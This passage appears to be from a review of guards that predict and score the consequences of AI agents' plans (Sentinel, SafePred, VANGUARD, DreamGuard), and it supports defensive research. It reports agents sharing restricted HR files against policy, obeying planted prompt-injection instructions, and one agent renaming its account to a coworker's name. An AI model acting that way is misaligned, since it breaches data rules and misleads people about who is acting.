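$$w(a, o) \propto \frac{1}{\mathrm{freq}(\mathrm{tool}(a), \mathrm{type}(o))}$$

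where $a$ is the call, $o$ is its result, and the denominator is how often that tool produced that type of result. A rare error thus counts for more than a common success.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent and five rehearsals per task, the choice of simulator had these effects:

| Simulator | Task accuracy (%) | Average similarity to the real responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.5 | 86.0 |
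| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 27.0 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extra weight on failures | 29.5 | 98.2 |
| Perfect simulator | 30.5 | – |

Even the untrained simulator helped here, unlike in the first experiment, because the full method also condenses the rehearsals into advice. The extra weight on failures hardly changed the average similarity but closed most of the remaining gap in accuracy, as one would expect if the rare responses matter most. This evidence is indirect, because Zeng and colleagues reported how many tasks the agent completed and how similar the responses were overall, but not how often each simulator missed a given kind of failure. The gain of 2.5 points is also small for a benchmark category on which the agent fails about 70% of the time even with perfect simulation.

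A more basic problem with applying this result to safety is that the training data counts a tool call as a failure only if it returns an error, and groups all successful calls to a tool into one type. Plan A's deletion is a successful call, and the harm occurs later, in a different program. The weighting would therefore give the deletion of the payroll folder the same weight as the deletion of an empty one. A simulator could learn every error message of the delete command and still approve plan A. To catch the harm, it would need training examples of calls that succeeded and then broke something else. These are harder to collect because somebody has to notice the damage and connect it to the call.

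### Sentinel: an explicit model of the facts

Sometimes the missing information exists in a company's systems but not in the agent's input. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The last is a planning document with guidance on pay. The human resources (HR) department put it there temporarily, and only HR and management may see it. Neither the file's name nor the folder listing shows this, and the agent shares all three files, as the user asked.

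A language model asked to predict the outcome would probably say that David receives three onboarding files. Wu and Gong's system, Sentinel, predicts the outcome from a graph of the organisation instead. They define the graph as

$$\mathcal{G} = (V, E, \tau, \pi)$$

The nodes $V$ are people, documents, projects and groups, and $\tau$ gives the type of each node. The edges $E$ are labelled relationships, such as membership of a group or a flow of data from a document to a person. The function $\pi$ gives each node properties that the agent does not see: whether a contact is active, how sensitive a document is, and who may read it.

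When the agent tries to share the folder, Sentinel intercepts the tool call and goes through five phases.

1. Translate. Sentinel turns the call into proposed changes to the graph. Here there are three, one data-flow edge from each file to David.
2. Fork. It creates an empty layer on top of the graph, using copy-on-write in the same way as the branching file systems do.
3. Mutate. It adds the three edges to the layer. The graph underneath stays as it was.
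4. Check. It tests the changed graph against seven invariants, which are conditions that must hold after any permitted action. One of them requires that a document restricted to HR flow only to people with an approved role. David is an engineer, so the third edge violates it.
5. Decide. It returns the most severe verdict that any invariant produced, which in this case is Block.

Sentinel can give three verdicts because an invariant can hold, fail, or be impossible to evaluate with the facts in the graph. If all seven invariants hold, the verdict is Allow. Four are hard, and violating any of them gives Block. They require that recipients be active contacts, that material from an internal conversation stay internal, that each document go only to people who may have it, and that emails not repeat distinctive figures from confidential documents. The other three are soft, and violating one gives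 Clarify, which means the user has to confirm. These cover a recipient who shares a name with a more likely one, a recipient outside the project's permitted circle, and the deletion of an email thread marked as important. An invariant that Sentinel cannot evaluate also gives Clarify.

Sentinel lets the agent read anything but keeps a list of what it has read. If the agent then emails someone, Sentinel adds an edge from every document on the list to the recipient. For example, if an agent reads a partner brochure and an internal financial report and then tries to email the partner a combined summary, Sentinel blocks the email, even though neither read would look suspicious on its own.

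Sentinel's whole check takes less than a millisecond on graphs of about 100 nodes. It checks one call at a time and does not compare alternatives, but the same mechanism could give each candidate plan its own layer and apply all of the plan's operations to that layer.

### The PhantomPolicy test

Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy, a benchmark with 60 cases in which the obvious action breaks a rule and 60 similar cases in which it is allowed. Five models attempted all 120 cases. Three were from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. People then reviewed all 600 records of what the agents had done and changed 32 of the original labels.

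Each model broke the rule in 54 to 59 of its 60 risky cases, and in 2 to 8 of the cases meant to be safe. The instructions probably increased the violations, because they told the agent to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions. Adding the company's general rules to the instructions, without the facts about individual files and people, cut the violations in the risky cases from 286 of 300 to 122. General rules can make a model more careful, but it can't apply a rule about HR documents without knowing which documents those are.

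Sentinel classified 93.0% of the original records correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter based only on visible content, such as amounts of money or the word "salary". The filter rarely raised a false alarm but caught 40% of the violations. Sentinel caught 267 of 304, or 88%, with five false alarms. Ten of the violations it missed had received Clarify, which counts as letting the action through in the scoring, but in practice a person would have had a chance to stop them. Wu and Gong are inconsistent about whether a Clarify on a harmless action counts as a false alarm, so it is hard to tell how often Sentinel would interrupt ordinary work.

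Wu and Gong call the conditions favourable because the graph contained every fact needed to judge every case. Other parts of the test also favoured Sentinel. The same team wrote the cases and the invariants, and the invariants cover the benchmark's eight categories of violation. The content filter was a handful of patterns, and Wu and Gong say it does not represent commercial products. Because Sentinel examined finished runs, the test can't show what an agent would do after a block, although Sentinel's verdict on a given call would be the same in live use. The agent might share the two harmless files and stop, or it might paste the third into an email.

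### When the graph is incomplete

No real company has a complete graph of itself. Wu and Gong define coverage as the share of violations for which the graph contains all the necessary facts:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{|\{v : F(v) \subseteq \mathrm{Facts}\}|}{|\mathcal{V}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of violations and $F(v)$ is the set of facts needed to detect violation $v$. Sentinel can't reliably catch a larger share of violations than this, however good its invariants are. An experiment measured how quickly detection worsens by removing people and documents from the graph at random, 50 times at each level.

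| Entities left in the graph | Violations caught, average | Violations caught, worst of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 65.0% |
| 70% | 68.9% | 45.0% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 28.3% |
| 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The 100% in the top row doesn't fit the main test, in which Sentinel missed 37 violations with a complete graph. The percentages seem to cover only the 60 designed violations and not the agents' unplanned behaviour, so the decline is more informative than the starting level. The 37 misses also undercut Wu and Gong's conclusion that the facts, and not the invariants, limit enforcement, since the graph was complete and they attribute the remaining errors to situations that the invariants did not anticipate.

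The worst trials show that some facts matter far more than others. Removing only the best-connected outside contact lowered detection by 23.3%, while removing any one of eight other entities, out of 26 critical ones, made no difference. Deleting the labels that mark people and documents as internal or external lowered detection to 40%. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by starting with its most frequent contacts and most widely used documents.

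As the graph lost facts, Sentinel missed more violations, but its false-alarm rate stayed at zero throughout, so operators could not have detected the problem from that rate. The Clarify verdict is meant for this situation, but it only helps when Sentinel detects that something is missing, and an absent edge often looks the same as a relationship that does not exist.

### What each method could find out about plan A

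Running the plan on a copy of the server can reveal a dependence that nobody has recorded. If the copy includes the payroll job and the job needs the deleted folder, the job fails. But the job reads the folder only sometimes, and a trial that ends right after the deletion would show a healthy server with plenty of free space. To catch the failure, someone has to run the scheduled jobs in the copy, with the kind of data that makes payroll read the old folder. This takes a general habit of running scheduled jobs after a deletion, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing about payroll.

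A language model that sees only the command would predict that the folder disappears, and might warn that other programs could depend on it. The warning is reasonable, but like a plan monitor's flag on deletions, it would apply to nearly every folder on the server. With the payroll script in its input, a good model could well spot the folder's path and predict the failure. It could also predict the finance department's answer in the fourth plan, but this is risky because a plausible answer is that nobody uses the folder any more. If the agent treated this invented reply as evidence, the simulation would have made the deletion more likely.

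Someone would have to extend the graph of a system like Sentinel to programs and folders, add an edge showing that payroll reads the old folder, and write an invariant against deleting anything that an active job reads. The system would then block plan A almost instantly and name payroll as the reason, however far away payday was. Sentinel's existing rule on deletions covers only email threads marked as important. Logs of which programs open which files could supply many of the edges, though three months of logs would miss a job that runs once a year.

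The methods can be combined. A language model could read the server's scripts and suggest which jobs to start in the copy, and a failure in the copy could be added to the graph as a new edge, so that later checks of the same folder take almost no computation. The methods can also all miss the same problem. If the administrator has forgotten that the payroll job exists, it may be missing from the copy, the model's input and the graph, and plan A would then pass all three checks. This agreement would be weak evidence that the plan is safe, because all three checks would have relied on the same incomplete information about the server.

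## How the risk of a plan is scored

Suppose the simulation includes payroll and correctly predicts that plan A can break it. The agent still has to compare this with what might go wrong in plans B and C, so it needs a risk score for each plan. The third premise is that a plan with a worse score would actually do more damage.

### Probability times severity

A common definition of risk multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

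$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of harm $i$ if the plan runs, and $s_i$ is the severity of that harm, from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst harm on the scale. The figures below are invented, and each plan has only one possible harm, so each sum has a single term.

| Plan | Possible harm | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Payroll fails and wages are wrong | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
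| B | A faulty check lets the script delete an irreplaceable original | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| C | The restart interrupts people's work | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The simulation shows that plan A will certainly delete the old folder, but the plan still gets a probability of harm because payroll reads that folder only sometimes. If one payroll run in five needs it, the probability of harm is 0.20.

Plan A comes last under almost any reasonable figures, but the order of B and C would flip if the severity of an interruption were 0.15 instead of 0.3, and nobody can measure severity that precisely. The sum also leaves out any harm that nobody thought of, so plan A's risk would come out as zero if payroll had been overlooked.

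### What an expected value hides

$R$ is an expected value, the average harm over many repetitions. Plans B and C have nearly the same average, even though B is almost always harmless but occasionally disastrous, while C causes a moderate nuisance one time in ten. The average also makes B look safer than it would be if the agent ran it routinely. If the agent did 100 clean-ups like B, each with an independent 2% chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster would be $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$.

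A worst-case rule scores each plan only by the most severe harm it could cause. C scores best, with a worst harm of 0.3, while A and B tie, although A's disaster is ten times as likely as B's. If the rule were applied literally, C would fail too, because a restart could in principle leave the server unable to start again. Anyone who uses the rule has to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to count, so it still depends on judgments of probability.

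Another option is to ban irreversible harm and rank the remaining plans by expected value. This excludes A and B, so C wins again. But the loss of an accountant's hour of unsaved work is also irreversible, so a literal ban would exclude all three plans. The ban therefore also needs thresholds. If it covers only irreversible harms with a severity above 0.5 and a probability above 5%, it excludes only A, and B then beats C on expected value. Which plan wins thus depends on the thresholds chosen.

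### Where the scores come from

A program can check the simulated state against fixed rules, as Sentinel does with its invariants. On the file server, one rule might require that payroll finish without an error. Such a check gives the same answer every time and can identify which rule failed. But it covers only harms that somebody wrote a rule for, and it usually returns pass or fail rather than a probability.

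A language model can score a description of the outcome. It may detect a harm that no rule covers, but its score can change from one attempt to the next, and it is often unclear what a given score means.

The last option is a predictor trained on past runs that people or models have labelled as harmful or harmless. It can be very fast, and it learns whatever standard of harm was used in the labels.

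Existing systems mix these sources. SafePred, JANUS and DreamGuard, described next, each score an agent's next action given the steps before it, so scoring a whole plan would require combining many of these scores.

### Judging predicted consequences against written rules

Some harm appears long after the action that caused it. If an agent clears old logs, for example, nothing breaks, but nobody can audit past events any more. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, built a guard for this kind of problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the screen contents, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of written safety policies. The model then does the following in one response:

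1. It predicts what will change on the screen.
2. It describes the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that would be hard to undo. It does this in a short summary and does not predict every later step, because errors would accumulate.
3. It lists the policies that the action would violate, with reasons.

A fixed rule converts the list of violations into a number $r$. If $r$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the agent may go ahead. If no proposed action passes, the model writes advice, and the agent revises its plan and tries again.

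Chen, Liao and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and on WASP, a set of web tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the agent reads. GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen3-Max made the predictions.

| Guard | OS-Harm: complied with policies (%) | OS-Harm: completed (%) | WASP: complied with policies (%) | WASP: completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
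| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety instructions | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard, which makes no forecast | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

These are good results, especially the completion rates, since guards often make agents safer by stopping them from doing useful work. However, on OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed and tripled the running time. A language model judged compliance. The agent proposed only one action at a time, so the experiment tested the cycle of warning and revision and not a choice among alternatives.

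There is much less evidence about delayed harm. Chen, Liao and colleagues classified 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk. Without any guard, the agent complied with the policies on 41 of these (93.2%), leaving only three violations to prevent. SafePred prevented all three. General safety instructions did too, but with them the agent completed almost none of the tasks. The success rate reported for SafePred on the 44 tasks, 35%, is the same as the rate for all 100, but subtracting the successes on short-term tasks from the total leaves 11 successes, one more than without a guard.

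The score $r$ can also be high when an action would do little damage. One policy, rated as high risk, requires every action to serve the user's task. In one example, an agent indenting some lines of code is about to give up because text on the screen tells it to stop, and this receives a risk score of 0.8. Obeying a planted instruction is a security failure, but the damage here would have been some unindented code. An agent that repeats a useless click gets a high score too. This makes sense for steering an agent, but in a comparison of plans, a clumsy, harmless plan could rank below a competent, dangerous one.

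### Training the forecast and the judgment together

A forecast can be accurate but useless for judging safety if it leaves out the harm. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) address this in *JANUS* by training one model both to forecast outcomes and to judge safety. In their example, which closely resembles the payroll problem, an agent has set up a computer for a 3D graphics job that depends on an old graphics driver. It later plans to install a newer driver to train a model. The update looks routine, but it would break the earlier setup.

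The model first writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will result. It then reads the summary together with the actual history, and labels the situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In training, it writes eight summaries for each example and makes eight judgments from each. A summary earns the reward

$$r^A = (1 - \lambda_A)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S, s) + \lambda_A u$$

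where $\mathrm{Sim}(S, s)$ is the similarity between the predicted summary $S$ and a summary $s$ of what really followed, and $u$ is the average reward of the judgments based on $S$, which depends mostly on whether their labels were correct. With the weight $\lambda_A$ at 0.5, a summary that leaves out the broken graphics job can earn at most part of the reward, however accurate the rest is.

Simulated agents and tools generated the training runs, and GPT-5.5 labelled the 75,180 examples taken from them. The trained guard, VANGUARD, then monitored an agent on four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of risky cases in which an attack succeeded or the agent acted unsafely.

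| | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 16.6 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 84.2 |
| Best of six other defences | 6.2 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 32.3 |
| VANGUARD | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

VANGUARD's largest gain is on LPS-Bench, where poor planning often makes long computer tasks dangerous. The next-best defence there was Qwen3-8B, the model VANGUARD was trained from, so the improvement comes from the training. The agent completed 68% of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks both with VANGUARD and without a guard.

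To find out how much the forecasts contribute, Xiong and colleagues removed them after training. Average harm on three of the benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. The increase slightly overstates the forecasts' value, because the model had learned to rely on them. A version that never learned to forecast did worse still, at 14.9%. When the model was given a summary of the true future instead of a forecast, harm was 5.2%, so better forecasts alone could remove only about a quarter of the original 7.2% on these benchmarks.

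Warning early is harder. When VANGUARD could see only the first quarter of a run, average harm was 28.0%, and harm on LPS-Bench was 49.8%. All these figures come from one training run and one evaluation. In the first version of the paper, Xiong and colleagues also caution that simulated runs may not reflect how real tools and users behave, and that the guard may not generalise to unfamiliar tools or different safety policies.

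VANGUARD's main weakness for comparing plans is that it returns a label. If two plans are both labeled "potentially unsafe", the label gives no reason to prefer one over the other. In the benchmark tests, only the label "unsafe" stopped the agent, so either plan would have gone ahead.

### Risk that builds up over several steps

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues for two separate scores, one for the harm that the next action would cause directly and one for the danger that has accumulated over the previous steps. Its example is an agent that publishes a confidential document in three ordinary steps, by finding an internal file, moving it to a shared workspace and then creating a public link to the workspace.

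DreamGuard keeps a compact numerical summary of the run so far and updates it at each step, so it doesn't have to read the whole history again. From this summary and the proposed action, it predicts the next summary and computes both scores. The training target for the accumulated score is

$$y_t = e^{-(t^{\mathrm{haz}} - t - 1)/\rho}$$

where $t$ is the current step, $t^{\mathrm{haz}}$ is the first harmful step and $\rho$ is 1.5. The target is therefore 1.0 one step before the harm, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. It is 0 at earlier steps and throughout harmless runs, and 1 at the harmful step itself.

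Because single warnings are noisy, DreamGuard smooths the accumulated score in two ways. It keeps a running average $p^{\mathrm{ema}}$, in which old values gradually fade, and a plain average $p^{\mathrm{win}}$ of the last few values. It then combines these with the immediate score $p^{\mathrm{haz}}$ by a rule called noisy-or:

$$S = 1 - (1 - w_1 p^{\mathrm{haz}})(1 - w_2 p^{\mathrm{ema}})(1 - w_3 p^{\mathrm{win}})$$

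The weights $w$ come from tuning, and $S$ becomes large when any one of the three signals is strong. If the immediate score reaches one threshold, DreamGuard blocks the action. If it doesn't, but $S$ reaches a second threshold, DreamGuard holds the action for a more cautious response. Otherwise, the action passes.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which danger builds up over several steps, and then applied it unchanged to three other benchmarks. They also tested SafePred on the same recorded runs.

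| | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | ASB | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard: unsafe runs stopped (%) | 96.3 | 76.9 | 74.2 | 77.2 |
| DreamGuard: safe runs stopped (%) | 3.7 | 29.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| SafePred: unsafe runs stopped (%) | 37.0 | 33.5 | 37.5 | 14.7 |
| SafePred: safe runs stopped (%) | 44.4 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 30.8 |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps early. On ASSE-Security, it did so in only 34.8%. DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds.

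SafePred reached 99% compliance in its own tests, but on two of the benchmarks here it stopped a larger share of the safe runs than of the unsafe ones. The setting probably explains part of the difference. SafePred was built for screens and works from whatever policies it receives, whereas these were records of tool calls, and a competing team ran the comparison. Still, a risk score that works in one environment may not work in another. Even in the tests by Chen, Liao and colleagues, SafePred was only slightly better than HarmonyGuard at labelling recorded actions as safe or unsafe, with 90.6% correct against 89.5%. Overall accuracy like this can also hide many missed risks, as *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* found for other predictors.

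In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent and mock tools, DreamGuard kept the agent safe in 35 of 48 dangerous cases, compared with 32 for the best competitor and 9 without a guard. It still failed to keep the agent safe in more than a quarter of these cases. The agent completed 47 of 52 harmless cases with DreamGuard, two fewer than without a guard.

SafePred's score reflects how serious the violated policies are but has no separate term for how likely the violation is, so it isn't the product of probability and severity. DreamGuard's score isn't either, because DreamGuard estimates whether harm is near but not how large it would be. It therefore treats a deleted draft and a deleted payroll database the same if both are labeled "hazardous".

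### Subtracting risk from progress

A plan that does nothing has almost no risk, so a useful comparison also has to reward getting the job done. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Router*, score both for an agent that types commands into network switches. It proposes five complete actions, each a command or a short sequence of commands, and a small model predicts what the switch would do in response. The agent then chooses

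$$a^\star = \arg\max_a \left(\hat{r}(a) - \lambda \hat{\rho}(a)\right)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted progress on the task, $\hat{\rho}$ is the predicted risk and $\lambda$ is the price of risk in units of progress. Risk here means changes to the network that are irreversible or highly disruptive. For example, if one connection to a neighbouring router has failed, a command that resets every connection would repair it but could briefly cut off parts of the network. That command should get a high $\hat{\rho}$.

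The value of $\lambda$ can change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose that plan A frees all the space the administrator wanted, for a progress of 1.0, and plan B frees 90% of it. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.88, so the agent chooses B. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 0.90 and 0.89, and the agent chooses A, accepting a 20% chance of wrecking payroll to free the last 10% of the space. With this kind of penalty, enough progress can outweigh any risk, so the procedure still needs its limit on acceptable harm.

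Chen, Li and colleagues trained the scoring part of their system on 300 executed commands that people had labelled for usefulness and risk. In a test on 140 requests, the full system, which also learns from its own results, chose a working command more often than simpler methods did. They measured success but not harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the risk term prevented any damage. A low rank also may not stop a dangerous command from running. If the top-ranked command fails, the agent may try the others in order until one works, to collect feedback for learning.

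### Calibration

A risk score is calibrated if plans cause harm as often as it predicts. For example, of the plans given a probability of 0.20, about a fifth cause harm. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 5% of all plans cause harm, a predictor that gives every plan a probability of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish riskier plans from safer ones.

The reverse problem is more likely in practice. A predictor can rank plans correctly by probability but still get the numbers wrong, which distorts the ranking by risk. For example, a language model might estimate the probabilities as 0.40 for A, 0.20 for C and 0.15 for B. The order is correct, but after multiplying by severity, B's risk is 0.15 and C's is 0.06, so C now looks much safer than B. Checking such estimates takes a lot of data when harm is rare. If the true probability of harm is 0.02 per run, 100 runs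 would show no harm 13% of the time.

DreamGuard's accumulated score isn't a probability in this sense, since a target of 0.26 means that the harm was three steps away. Lin and colleagues calibrate the thresholds instead. They take a set of safe runs, record the highest score in each, and sort these $n$ values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value at position

$$k = \min\left(\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,\ n\right)$$

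where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 safe runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th value, and a new safe run has at most about a 10% chance of exceeding it. Using the highest score in each run matters because a long plan has more chances to set off an alarm. If the calibration runs were mostly short, plan B's 120 operations could trigger one even if every operation were safe.

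This procedure controls how often the guard interrupts safe work, but it doesn't limit how much harm gets through. It also works only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. DreamGuard's thresholds came from SafetyDrift, where it stopped 3.7% of safe runs, but with the same thresholds it stopped 29.4% of safe runs on AgentDojo. An administrator would need to collect safe runs from the company's own server, and collect new ones when the server's use changed.

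Grades cause a different problem when they are averaged. Suppose a language model grades plans on a scale where 0 means no harm, 1 minor harm, 2 serious harm and 3 catastrophic harm. Because its grades can be inconsistent, the agent has it grade each plan four times and averages the results. Plan A gets 0, 0, 0 and 3, because only one of the gradings takes payroll into account, and plan C gets 1 every time. Plan A then looks safer, with an average of 0.75 compared with 1 for plan C.

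The average treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, but the grades only put the harms in order. If catastrophic harm is ten times as bad as minor harm, A averages 2.5 units of minor harm and C averages 1, which reverses the ranking. Each grade therefore needs a severity before the results can be averaged. Even then, the single 3 doesn't mean that plan A fails a quarter of the time, because the other three answers overlooked payroll. It would be most useful to check whether the fourth answer is right.

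### How little clean runs prove

Another way to estimate the probability of harm is to run the plan on the copy many times and count the failures. Suppose that $n$ independent runs all end without harm. If the true probability of harm per run is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

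$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs | Highest rate of harm still compatible with them (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger numbers of runs, $3/n$ is a good approximation of the limit. A single clean run rules out almost nothing except a plan that nearly always fails, yet a simple version of the five-step procedure compares candidates by one trial each. Twenty runs would probably expose plan A, since a plan with a 20% chance of harm per run would complete all of them without harm only about 1% of the time. Plan B, with a 2% chance, would do so about two times in three. These limits apply only to a plan fixed in advance, because picking the lowest of several risk scores tends to pick one that underestimates the risk.

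Fast copying makes 300 runs practical, but it doesn't make them independent. If every run starts from the same snapshot, with the same date and payroll data, a plan without random steps will do the same thing 300 times, which is little more informative than running it once. The runs have to vary in the ways the real server varies. For example, one in five payroll runs needs the old folder, so some of the simulations must include a payroll run that needs it.

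The bound also assumes a faithful copy, since plan A would pass all 300 runs on a copy without the payroll job.

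## What the number of operations measures

A risk score depends on estimates of probability and severity, whereas anyone can count the operations in a plan. The count can be used to identify the safer plan only if longer plans do more damage, at least on average. There are good reasons to expect this, but the result depends heavily on what counts as one operation.

### The case for short plans

Every operation is a chance to make a mistake. If each operation has an independent 1% chance of failure, about 89% of runs of plan C and 30% of runs of plan B would be flawless, the same figures as for prediction errors. The probability of a flawless run falls below half at 69 operations. Short plans are also easier to review, since an administrator can think carefully about one command but will probably skim 120. They usually cost less because an agent that chooses its actions one at a time needs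 a new response from its model for each.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to whole tasks, measuring task length by the time a person would need. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

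### Do errors add up step by step?

The 30% estimate for plan B is probably far too low. The plan repeats the same three operations for 40 files, so if they work for the first file, they will probably work for most of the others. If each operation (copy, check and delete) had a single 1% chance of error covering all 40 files, the plan would succeed 97% of the time.

Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by planting mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers and measuring its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of planted mistakes rose, including in larger models. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect. But they could still be affected by a problem described in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), where an agent omits a filter when building a table and later steps reuse the table as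 if it were correct, so the result can be wrong even if every later step is flawless.

Long runs also give an agent more chances to notice a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs. The original fault appeared at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contained only failures, so the study can't show how often agents correct themselves.

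Failures can also increase the number of operations. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If a candidate plan is a recording of an agent's trial run, its count may therefore include many failed attempts that are unnecessary in the live run.

It is also unclear whether the risk per minute stays constant. Ord, who proposed the half-life model, later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths aren't enough to determine this, because the risk can seem to fall with length even when it is constant within every task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half have 10%. The average success rate is then 58% for 12-step tasks and 43% for 24-step tasks, whereas a single constant risk that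 gave 58% at 12 steps would give only 34% at 24.

Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once, which shows how much of the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others. He applied this to public data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For five leading models in an earlier data release, the results were evidence against a constant or falling risk, given several assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In a later release, the result depended on the source of the human completion times. There is still no reliable way to convert a number of steps into a probability of failure.

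### Four ways to count

Suppose that the old folder in plan A contains 4,000 files. If files and services are the objects, the three plans have these counts:

| What is counted | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 | 120 | 12 |
| Tool calls that change state | 1 | 80 | 12 |
| Distinct objects changed at any point | 4,000 | 80 | 12 |
| Objects that differ between start and end | 4,000 | 80 | 11 |

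Plan B's 40 checks only read files, which leaves 80 calls that change state, affecting 40 originals and 40 archive copies. Plan C changes 11 logs and restarts a service, but the service is running again at the end, so it doesn't appear in the last row.

Counting affected objects instead of calls moves Plan A from best to worst. Its command contains only the folder's name, so someone has to inspect the folder or simulate the plan to find the 4,000 files. A branching file system makes the affected objects easy to count because its delta layer already records what each plan changed.

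The number of calls can also be much larger than the number of changes. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name of the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent.

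Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, define the difference between start and end formally. They describe a state as the set of facts that are true in it, and the disruption of a plan $\pi$ as

$$\mathcal{D}(\pi) = |\mathcal{I} \,\triangle\, \Gamma(\mathcal{I}, \pi)|$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the starting state, $\Gamma(\mathcal{I}, \pi)$ is the state after the plan, and $\triangle$ selects the facts that are true in only one of the two. In one example, a truck delivers two packages. Two plans have the same number of actions, but one leaves the truck where it started and has a disruption of 4, while the other leaves it elsewhere and has a disruption of 6. In a satellite-scheduling problem, the cheapest plan costs 9 and changes 8 facts, and another costs 12 and changes only 3.

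These experiments also offer some support for short plans. In most of the problems, the lowest-cost plan caused as little disruption as the plans that Pozanco and colleagues had optimised to minimise disruption. Depending on the method and settings, optimisation reduced disruption in 10 to 37% of cases. However, these were standard planning problems, where an action typically changes a few facts. A shell command can change thousands, so cost is likely to be a much poorer guide to disruption on a file server.

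The unit matters as well. If the difference were measured in bytes, it would penalise the task itself, since freeing space means removing bytes.

### Hard cases for counting

In the example from Chen, Li and colleagues, the command `clear bgp *` resets every connection to repair one. Routers use BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, to exchange information about which destinations they can reach. A command that resets only the faulty connection is also a single operation, so the number of calls is the same for both.

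If the router has 200 connections, the first command changes 200 objects and the second changes 1. But the difference between the starting and final states may be the same for both, because the other 199 connections come back up. The harm happens while they are down. Pozanco and colleagues also have a faster approximation of disruption, which counts each departure from the starting state even if a later action reverses it. They treat this as an inaccuracy, but it is an advantage for `clear bgp *`, because the approximation would count all the connections that went down.

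Checks cause trouble for the count of tool calls. Without its 40 checks, plan B would have only 80 operations. Suppose that each copy fails 1% of the time and that a check misses 5% of failed copies. The probability of losing at least one original is then

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\% \quad \text{without checks}, \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.05)^{40} \approx 2\% \quad \text{with them.}$$

The longer plan is much safer. Counting only the calls that change state solves this particular problem, because both versions then have 80.

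Adding a backup can make a plan look worse on all four counts. Suppose plan A first copies the old folder to another machine and then deletes the original. The plan now has two calls instead of one, both of which change state, and it affects 8,000 files instead of 4,000. But the backup lets the administrator restore the folder if payroll fails.

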